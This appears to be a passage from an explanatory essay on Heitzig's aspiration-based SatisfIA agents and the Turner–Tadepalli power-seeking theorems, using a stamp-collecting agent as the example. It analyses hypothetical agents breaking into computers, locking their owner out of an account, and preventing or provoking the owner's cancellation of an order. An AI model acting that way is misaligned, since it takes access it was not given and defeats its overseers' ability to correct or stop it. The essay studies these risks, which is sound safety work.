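Heitzig's objection does apply to arguments that count plans while the goal stays fixed. Suppose the stamp collector can place a bulk order for 110 stamps, or break into a factory's computers and print any number of stamps from 0 to 999. With a threshold of 100 and no upper bound, 900 of the 901 acceptable plans start with the break-in. With an upper bound of 150, 51 of the 52 acceptable plans do. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the upper bound reduces the probability of a break-in only from 99.9 to 98 per cent. If it chooses differently, the number of plans may not matter.

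Heitzig is also right about his own algorithms, but for a different reason. An agent that uses a safety criterion distinguishes between plans with the same expected Total, so its choice no longer depends only on expected scores, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour, because Turner and Tadepalli include only quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Turner lists decision rules with a built-in bias against seeking power, such as imitating people, as a way to avoid the argument's conclusion. The two researchers therefore disagree less than their exchange suggests. A two-sided range alone doesn't make power-seeking less common across goals, but a good safety criterion might.

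Heitzig wants some of these criteria to measure the agent's power at each step. He mentions measures such as empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes, and the number of states the agent can reach. Counting those states may take too much computation in a complex world, so his group was looking for approximations that an agent can calculate step by step. He thought these approximations might be good enough, but he didn't claim to have shown it.

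How worrying the theorem is depends on whether "most goals" is the right thing to count. Designers don't choose a goal by shuffling values among outcomes. Someone who wants 110 stamps won't give an agent a goal that values an empty album and a flooded kitchen as much as they value 110 stamps. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems don't establish the kind of convergence on power that arguments for existential risk need. Turner and Tadepalli themselves say their results don't prove that people will build misaligned, power-seeking agents. They list cases in which the results may not be a concern, including agents that share human interests and agents whose choices can't be redirected from one outcome to another by changing the goal.

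The theorem also concerns agents that choose an outcome and then reach it, which requires skill. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. A weak agent may never reach the outcomes that require power, whatever its goal. For a capable agent with a badly specified goal, the argument gives a reason to expect power-seeking by default, and an upper bound on the expected score doesn't remove that reason.

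### When a limited goal causes conflict

A reader of the SatisfIA project's introduction objected that the main problem is conflicting goals, whether or not the agent maximizes. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with people, because they would shut it down if they knew its goal. The surest way to get the paperclips might then be to take away people's ability to interfere.

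A two-sided range on the expected Total gives the agent some room to avoid such a conflict. Suppose the stamp collector's owner has a 20 per cent chance of cancelling any order. A bulk order for 110 stamps then yields 88 on average, below the threshold of 100. The agent could lock the owner out of the account, but it could also order 130 stamps, which yields 104 on average. SatisfIA's algorithm can treat a likely cancellation like unreliable transport and aim for a higher Total when the order goes through.

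This stops working when people object strongly to the task. If the owner cancels 95 per cent of orders, the agent needs 2,000 stamps from each remaining order to average 100. If no honest supplier has that many, the only plans left in the range may be ones that interfere with the owner. The upper bound limits how many stamps the agent may expect, but the owner's resistance is still an obstacle.

Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem. He called the aspiration-based approach a potentially necessary ingredient for safety, but not a complete plan. In his view, an AI system's goals always come from tasks that authorized people give it, so conflicts over those goals are conflicts between people. The system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips because that would probably interfere with what other people want. For the most powerful systems, he suggested that some form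 of human jury might have to approve each plan. He expected such a jury to reject almost all tasks that ask for a maximum and to accept almost no tasks except those with limited targets.

This reply assumes that designers write the decision algorithm by hand. If an agent acquires its goals in training, refusing bad tasks doesn't remove a bad goal it already has. The system also has to predict which tasks people would object to, which requires some of the knowledge about human wishes that its measured score leaves out. But deciding whether a task is acceptable takes less of that knowledge than assigning a value to every possible outcome. Most people could reject a trillion paperclips without knowing how many would be ideal.

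Approval at the start also doesn't help if the owner changes her mind. She may approve an order for 110 stamps on Monday and want to cancel it on Wednesday. The agent could then prevent the cancellation and still keep the expected Total within the range. Designers could calculate the expected Total only over the cases where nobody cancels, so that the agent would gain nothing by preventing a cancellation. But the agent might then have a reason to provoke a cancellation whenever a delivery was about to fall short.
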